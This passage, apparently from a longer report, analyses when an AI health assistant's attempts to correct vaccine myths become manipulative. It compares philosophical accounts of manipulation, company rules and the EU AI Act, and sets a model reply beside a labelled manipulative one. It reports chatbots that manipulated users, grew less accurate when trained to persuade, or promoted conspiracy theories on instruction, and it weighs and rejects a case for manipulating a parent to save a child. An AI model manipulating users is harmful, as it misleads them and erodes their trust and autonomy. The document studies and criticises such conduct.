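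Finally, a vaccine version of the experiment should count the tactics in the vaccine conversations themselves and have people check the AI judge's decisions. Researchers could tell parents what the chatbot had done, then ask whether they stood by their choice. They could also check whether parents who had been pressured brought their children back for the next autumn's flu vaccine as often as parents who had heard only the facts.

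## Which ways of correcting a belief are manipulative

Akbulut and colleagues counted manipulative tactics in a chatbot's replies using a list of eight they had agreed on beforehand. Philosophers still disagree about what makes such tactics manipulative, and the disagreement matters most when the assistant is right. If an assistant frightens a parent into accepting that the flu vaccine doesn't cause flu, the parent ends up with a true belief, but the main accounts of manipulation differ on whether that excuses frightening them.

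### Four accounts of manipulation

Medical ethicists have often placed manipulation on a scale between rational persuasion and coercion. Klenk (2024) objects in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* that some influence, such as dressing up for a job interview, is neither persuasion nor coercion and still doesn't seem manipulative, an example he takes from the philosopher Robert Noggle. So a useful account also has to explain what manipulation is.

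Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which the target doesn't notice and couldn't easily notice. By this definition, a system can manipulate people even when its conclusion is true. In the HPV vaccine trial by Sehgal and colleagues, GPT-4o was instructed to persuade parents who had read that AI is neutral, so its influence was partly hidden even when its facts were right. Telling the parents that it aimed to persuade them would have removed the problem.

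But people can see manipulation happening and still be manipulated. In an example from Anne Barnhill, an estate agent fills a house with the smell of fresh cookies, and the buyers know why. Klenk adds the example of companies that make subscriptions exhausting to cancel, which customers notice. Klenk also objects on moral grounds to the view that manipulation has to be hidden, because the obvious remedy would then be to train people to spot it, which puts the burden on the victims.

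A second account, which Cass Sunstein and others have defended, defines manipulation as influence that bypasses a person's reasoning. The working definition given earlier is a version of this account. Here too, influence can be manipulative even when its conclusion is true, and also when it is done openly. A chatbot that told a parent it was about to make them feel guilty, and then did so, would still be relying on guilt rather than on the parent's reasoning.

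Peer pressure is a counterexample to the view that manipulation bypasses reason. A parent who vaccinates because other parents would otherwise avoid her may have reasoned carefully about the consequences of refusing. The view also seems too broad. People accept most of what a trusted source tells them without deliberating, and if that counts as bypassing reason, every parent who takes a doctor's word for what is in a vaccine has been manipulated.

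Noggle instead defines manipulation by the influencer's intention to give someone a faulty mental state, such as a false belief, an inappropriate desire or an emotion that doesn't fit the facts. This account is the most lenient towards a system that tries to give people true beliefs, because it isn't faulty to believe that the vaccine can't cause flu. But a parent might still reach that belief through a faulty mental state, such as a terror of flu out of proportion to the risk or the false belief that the chatbot has no agenda.

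Some manipulation, however, seems to involve no such intention. Klenk describes software that tests several versions of a web page and automatically keeps whichever sells most. The owner only wants a page that works, but the version the software keeps may trick visitors. Similarly, the chatbots that Hackenburg and colleagues trained to persuade became less accurate, although nobody wanted them to make false claims.

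Klenk's own account is meant to cover such cases. On this view, influence is manipulative if it aims at an effect and the method wasn't chosen out of a wish to show people good reasons. Manipulators need not want to deceive anyone; they are indifferent to reasons and use whatever works, which may be the truth. Klenk applies the idea to software by asking what function a message serves, so software can manipulate without having intentions. A vaccine chatbot that a developer had tuned only to raise parents' intention to vaccinate would be manipulative even if everything it said were true.

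This account also has trouble with some cases. The job applicant chose the suit because suits work. Similarly, a clinic might send its reminders at six in the evening because more parents respond then. The timing gives nobody a reason to vaccinate, but it doesn't seem to manipulate anyone either. Klenk acknowledges a related risk that the account might count every system that generates text as manipulative, which would make the label useless.

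Since each account misses something, Zachary Kenton and colleagues combined several in 2021 and counted influence as manipulative if it bypasses reason, tricks people or puts pressure on them. The list of eight tactics in the supplement experiment works in much the same way. Klenk objects that a combined definition wrongly labels influence as manipulative wherever any of its parts would, and that the different kinds of manipulation it covers need different remedies. For example, a notice saying "this chatbot recommends vaccination" reveals a hidden aim but doesn't stop the chatbot from using guilt to persuade people.

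Klenk also doubts that anyone can recognise manipulation from the words alone. "You promised to give it to me!" could be part of a guilt trip or a fair complaint. If Klenk is right, an AI judge that reads only the replies will make mistakes however well its developers train it.

### The methods compared

The table applies the four accounts to methods that researchers have tested or that an assistant might use. In each case, the conclusion is taken to be true and every statement accurate, so any "yes" is an objection to the method alone. The answers are judgements about typical cases, and a philosopher who holds one of the accounts might well dispute some of them.

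| Method | Hidden influence | Bypassing reason | Faulty mental state | Indifference to reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain correction | No | No | No | No |
| Warning in advance | No | If it teaches blanket distrust | If it exaggerates the threat | Not if the aim is to inform |
| Presumptive opening | If parents don't notice the default | Partly | If it implies there is no choice | If chosen because fewer parents object |
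| Reflective listening used to steer | If the listener poses as neutral | Partly | If it distorts what the parent weighs | If chosen only to get agreement |
| Fear appeal | Usually not | Often | If the fear exceeds the risk | If chosen for its effect |
| Appeal to norms or experts | No | Partly | Not if relevant | If chosen for its effect |
| Selective true evidence | Yes | Not obviously | Yes | Yes |
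| Tailoring to personality | Usually | If it plays on a trait | If it exploits a weakness | Usually |
| Nurse persona | If parents think a nurse is replying | Partly | If parents think a nurse is replying | If chosen only to gain trust |
| Undisclosed aim to persuade | Yes | Not if the arguments are sound | If parents think it is neutral | Not by itself |

Only plain correction avoids all four, and it also has the best evidence that it reduces false beliefs.

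The accounts differ most over selective true evidence. If an assistant tells a parent only the facts that favour the vaccine, the parent may still reason well about them, so the assistant hasn't obviously bypassed their reasoning. The fault lies in what the assistant left out. Defenders of the bypassing account could reply that withholding evidence impairs reasoning, which seems fair, but this requires a much broader idea of bypassing. Noggle's account covers the case more easily, since the assistant is trying to create a false impression, such as that the injection has no side effects.

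An undisclosed aim produces the opposite pattern. If GPT-4o gave parents sound arguments for the HPV vaccine, their reasoning was fully engaged, but they didn't know they were hearing only one side's case. A developer doesn't need to decide which account is right, because disclosing the aim satisfies both and, judging by the conspiracy experiments, probably weakens the correction only slightly.

On Klenk's account, whether a presumptive opening is manipulative depends on why the speaker chose it. A nurse who says "Your daughter is due for her flu vaccine today" to tell the parent what the schedule recommends is giving a reason. If a clinic adopts the same sentence because a trial found that more parents agree when they hear it, the wish to give reasons no longer explains the choice. That seems unfair to the clinic, since the parent hears the same words and using evidence about what works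 is normally good practice. A sensible compromise is to choose the most effective of the methods that give the parent honest reasons. The clinic can then use the trial to choose its wording, but it can't choose a sentence that makes refusing sound impossible.

Reflective listening passes the same test if the counsellor openly favours the vaccine. But if the counsellor steers away from every mention of side effects, they are using the parent's own words to present selective evidence.

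Fear can be rational. A parent who is frightened by the figure quoted earlier, that 9 in every 100 children with measles get pneumonia, has understood it. A photograph of one very sick child shows how bad measles can be, but not how often it is that bad. Noggle and Sunstein could both object to the photograph, but neither would need to object to the figure.

Appeals to experts and appeals to norms should also be judged separately. A parent can't test a vaccine at home, so paediatricians' judgement is a reason to believe it is safe, provided they are reliable on the subject. What other parents do is weaker evidence, because most of them haven't studied the question either and some may be copying one another. A true statement that most families vaccinate can correct a parent who thought almost nobody does. But if a parent asked whether the vaccine causes flu, the same statement changes the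 subject from whether that claim is true to whether they want to stand out.

Tailoring a correction to a parent's reasons is quite different from tailoring it to their personality. Sehgal and colleagues gave GPT-4o each parent's main reason for not vaccinating, and responding to that reason is what a good doctor does. Tailoring to personality would mean using the same facts to write an alarming message for anxious parents and a message about their neighbours for conformist parents. Klenk cites work by Matz and colleagues, who found that GPT-3's messages were more persuasive when matched to a reader's traits. In the much larger political study, though, personal information added very little to persuasion. The benefit is doubtful, and a parent who discovered that an assistant had diagnosed them as anxious and acted on it would have good reason to be angry.

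Parents in the Chinese trial chose the nurse persona from a menu in a chatbot, so few can have believed that a nurse was typing. The name could still imply a qualification that the software doesn't have. A developer who wants a warm, simple style can label it "plain answers" instead of giving it a job title.

### When the belief is false and a life is at stake

Suppose measles is spreading at the daughter's school. The parent still believes that the MMR vaccine causes autism after hearing a clear explanation, but the assistant predicts that a guilt-inducing story about another child would change their mind. May the assistant tell the story?

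There is a serious case for saying yes. The parent wants a healthy child and is mistaken only about how to keep her healthy, so the story would serve the parent's own goal. The daughter is the one at risk, and she had no say. People also accept non-rational influence for much worse reasons, such as when advertisers use charm and envy to sell soft drinks. Philosophers who think manipulation is wrong often mean only that it counts against an action and can be outweighed. Klenk leaves open whether the benefits of a manipulative public health message could outweigh its wrongness.

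The usual objection is paternalism, meaning interference with people's choices for their own good. It applies fully when an adult is deciding about their own flu vaccine. It is weaker here, because the assistant would be protecting a child from a parent's mistake, and parents' authority over their children has limits. But societies that enforce those limits mostly do so openly. French law requires most childhood vaccines, and a parent who objects can read the law, campaign against it or challenge it in court. A parent who has been manipulated with a guilt-inducing story doesn't know there is anything to challenge, and nobody gave the assistant the power to decide.

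Influence that doesn't appeal to careful deliberation can be acceptable in an emergency. In an example Klenk takes from Sunstein, a passenger who yells at a driver to avoid a crash does nothing wrong. The driver has a second to react, wants to avoid the crash and will understand the shout immediately afterwards. But a parent deciding about a vaccine usually has hours or days, even in an outbreak, which is time for another explanation or a call to the child's doctor.

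If the parent is grateful later, that is some evidence that the assistant acted well. But Klenk raises the possibility of an AI system that changes people's views about what counts as manipulation. Their approval would then result from the influence it was supposed to justify.

The assistant may also be wrong about the facts. Emotional pressure can persuade people of a false conclusion about as well as a true one. But an assistant that has to rely on accurate evidence is less convincing when it is wrong, as GPT-4o was when researchers told it to be accurate.

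Suppose an assistant discusses 100,000 claims about vaccines and is wrong about 7% of them, the average error rate on myths in the multiple-choice test by Chen and colleagues. Suppose also, using invented percentages, that pressure moves 10% of people towards whatever the assistant concludes, while evidence moves 8% when the assistant is right and 3% when it is wrong.

| | Pressure | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
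| Moved towards the truth (93,000 conversations) | 9,300 | 7,440 |
| Moved towards a falsehood (7,000 conversations) | 700 | 210 |

Pressure leads 1,860 more people to a true belief and 490 more to a false one. On these numbers, it does more good than harm unless misleading one person does at least 3.8 times as much harm as correcting one person does good, so the possibility of error alone doesn't settle the question. But the ratio could easily be that high. Many people who give up the flu myth still don't get vaccinated, while an assistant that overlooks the rule against live vaccines in pregnancy and talks a pregnant woman into one could put her pregnancy at risk.

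An assistant's scale is a reason both for and against manipulation. If manipulation led one more parent in every hundred to vaccinate, 300,000 conversations a week would produce 3,000 extra vaccinations, and giving those up would require a very good reason. But a doctor who manipulates one family makes one exception, while an assistant that does so has in effect adopted a policy for everyone in similar circumstances. Its mistakes then recur in every such conversation, and a single leaked transcript can discredit all of its honest answers. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, makes a similar argument. It says that because Claude talks to so many people, a dishonest act that seems justified locally can severely damage trust in it afterwards. The parents who trust health agencies least are the ones an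 assistant most needs to reach, and they would probably be the least forgiving of manipulation.

Another argument for steering parents is that no presentation is neutral. In the trial described earlier, the flu vaccine caused about one extra fever for every 90 adults, which also means that about 89 of every 90 had no extra fever. Both statements are true, but they leave different impressions. The order of a reply matters too, because whatever comes first will probably get more attention. On this argument, an assistant that can't avoid influencing parents might as well influence them towards health.

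An assistant can't avoid some influence, because it has to present the facts in some order, but that doesn't make every kind of influence acceptable. Some measurement error is also unavoidable, and researchers still can't report whatever number they like. An assistant can easily avoid inventing a deadline or exploiting guilt, and it can give both versions of the fever figure. When it has to choose one version, it can use the one that makes the size of the risk easiest to understand, rather than the one that makes the parent most likely to book an appointment.

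The case for manipulation also depends on its working better than honesty, and there is little evidence that it does. The conversations about conspiracy theories lost most of their effect without evidence and reasoning, and frightening pictures and stories have done little to promote vaccination. The supplement experiment is the main evidence that manipulation works better, but it didn't compare manipulation with a complete and accurate answer.

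A manipulative story may still sometimes be the only thing that would save a child. An assistant can't reliably recognise those cases, because it can't confirm what the parent says about the outbreak and can't be sure that honesty will fail. A rule against manipulation will occasionally lead to harm, perhaps serious harm, but a rule that allows manipulation whenever the assistant is confident enough looks worse, because it wouldn't prevent the mistakes the assistant is confident about.

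Consent makes a difference. Klenk notes that some people might willingly adopt a health assistant that uses manipulative tactics on them. For example, an adult who keeps putting off a flu vaccine could ask an assistant to nag them until they book. They chose the method, can end it, and are deciding about their own health. A parent who merely mentions the flu myth has not agreed to such tactics.

### What the written rules forbid

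In Anthropic's constitution, Askell and colleagues allow Claude to change people's beliefs only through legitimate means, such as evidence, demonstrations and sound arguments, even when its conclusion is correct. Claude may appeal to emotion or self-interest only if the appeal is "accurate and relevant", so it could mention that measles sometimes causes pneumonia but couldn't exploit a parent's guilt. It also may not create false impressions through technically true statements or selective emphasis. The accuracy instruction that Costello and colleagues tested permitted both.

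The constitution also gives a practical test, which is that Claude should treat it as a warning sign if it is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, or in a way it expects the person would be upset to discover. This test is similar to the hidden influence account but broader. It applies to the guilt-inducing story even if the parent could see what the assistant was doing, because the assistant would hardly want to add "I chose this story because I thought it would make you feel guilty".

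The constitution is less firm on two points. Askell and colleagues define manipulation as influence through "illegitimate means that bypass their rational agency", but the word "illegitimate" leaves much of the philosophical dispute unresolved, and they admit that the line can be ethically complicated. The constitution also doesn't absolutely prohibit dishonesty, though they want the rule against it to be close to absolute. Businesses that build on Claude may give it a different name and personality, but they may not have it deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks, or use deceptive tactics that could harm users. A nurse persona could therefore be acceptable under these rules until a parent asks whether they are talking to a real nurse.

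OpenAI's equivalent is its Model Spec, which it revised on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announces a new structure built on five values. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), these include honesty and human agency, where human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Frightening a parent into the right choice would not strengthen this ability.

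The revised text comes close to addressing the hard case directly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage warning that a model which privately decides what someone "really" wants is substituting its own judgement, "risking paternalism or worse". The model may raise overlooked consequences and help the person reconsider, but it may not treat its prediction of what they would eventually decide as a decision they have already made. In the outbreak case, the model would be allowed to explain a second time and warn the parent frankly about measles, but not to try to bring about the choice it predicts the parent would eventually make.

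Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. This matters here because it is difficult to weigh a child's life against a parent's judgement. He also reports that OpenAI's red lines are unchanged. One of them, in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), rules out letting anyone use its models for targeted or large-scale manipulation, or for undermining human autonomy. It contains no exception for good causes, so a health agency that used a chatbot to shame thousands of parents into vaccinating would appear to breach it.

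Written rules are evidence of how a company wants its models to behave, but the models can behave differently. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, usually promoted conspiracy theories when researchers instructed it to. Training against manipulation is hard partly because it often relies on people to label manipulative replies. Klenk notes that users have a questionable record of spotting such replies, and participants in the supplement experiment rated the manipulating model more helpful.

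Article 5 of the EU's AI Act is law, not a company's policy, and has applied since February 2025. Its ban on manipulation has several conditions, and all of them must hold:

- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- The aim or the effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- As a result, they make a decision that they would not otherwise have made.
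- That decision causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

Because of the last condition, whether the Act applies depends on whether the chatbot argues for or against the vaccine. A chatbot that uses invented horror stories to talk a parent out of the measles vaccine during an outbreak could meet all four conditions, since the harm can fall on another person, in this case the daughter. If it used invented stories to talk the parent into the vaccine, it might also meet the first three, but vaccination is unlikely to cause significant harm. The ban would probably not apply unless the stories themselves caused serious psychological harm. Both chatbots would be in the wrong under the constitution and the Model Spec.

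The threshold is defensible in a law, because fines for every pushy chatbot would be excessive and hard to enforce. But it lets a developer comply with Article 5 and still manipulate parents. It may also be unclear whether "purposefully" applies to a system that learned manipulative techniques only because they worked, which is the case Klenk designed the indifference account to cover.

### Two true replies to the same parent

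Suppose the parent tells an assistant that their daughter won't be getting the flu vaccine because it gives people flu. The assistant can see that the nearest clinic has two appointments left tomorrow and thirty on Thursday. The first two columns below each form a complete reply when read from top to bottom, and every statement in both is true.

| Acceptable reply | Manipulative reply | What differs |
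|---|---|---|
| The flu vaccine can't give your daughter flu. | Flu has killed healthy children. | The first line answers the parent. The second opens with the worst outcome and doesn't mention that it is rare. |
| The injection contains killed virus or a single protein from the virus, and the virus in the nasal spray is too weak to cause flu. | Plenty of people who say the vaccine causes flu have never read a study about it. | One gives a reason that the parent can check. The other makes the belief embarrassing to hold. |
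| People do sometimes fall ill soon afterwards, because other viruses go round in the same months and protection takes about two weeks. | Your daughter can't make this choice for herself. | One explains the experience that makes the myth believable. The other reminds the parent of their responsibility without helping them to exercise it. |
| After the injection she might have a sore arm, a headache, aches or a mild fever for a day or two. | In one large trial, tiredness was almost as common after a dummy injection as after the vaccine. | The trial also found more sore arms and fevers after the vaccine. The manipulative reply picks the one comparison that makes it look free of side effects. |
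| Most children with flu recover at home, but it sometimes puts healthy children in hospital. US paediatricians recommend the vaccine from six months. | The doctors who recommend it trained for years to make this kind of judgement. | One reports what doctors advise and gives a reason for it. The other uses their training to make disagreement feel presumptuous. |
| It's your decision. Did something happen that made you wonder about it? | If she ended up in hospital this winter, you might always wonder whether you could have prevented it. | One invites a doubt that the assistant could answer. The other makes the parent imagine their own guilt, again with no indication of how likely the event is. |
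| If you'd like an appointment, the nearest clinic has two left tomorrow and thirty on Thursday. | The nearest clinic has only two appointments left tomorrow. Shall I take one? | Leaving out Thursday creates a shortage that doesn't exist. |

The manipulative reply leaves out the fact that the vaccine can't cause flu. The parent might have their daughter vaccinated and still believe the myth. If she started coughing the following week, the cough would seem to prove it, and the assistant would find it harder to persuade the parent to accept the next vaccination.

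Different lines count as manipulative under each account. The missing appointments are a hidden influence. The lines about guilt and embarrassment put pressure on the parent instead of engaging their reasoning, and the trial result is included to create a false belief about side effects. Klenk's account best explains what the lines have in common, which is that each is included because it pushes the parent towards booking. Klenk suggests comparing a system's actual reply with the one it would have given if it had aimed to reveal reasons. Here, the second reply would look much like the left-hand column and contain almost none of the manipulative reply's lines.

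The disclosure test from Claude's constitution also separates the two replies. An assistant could comfortably add "I mentioned the other viruses because they may explain why people fall ill after the vaccine" to the acceptable reply, but not "I left out Thursday because I wanted you to hurry" to the manipulative one.

Several of the manipulative lines would be good answers to other questions. A parent who asks how dangerous flu can be should hear that it has killed healthy children, and roughly how often. A parent who asks whether the vaccine makes people tired should get the trial result, along with the figures for sore arms and fever.
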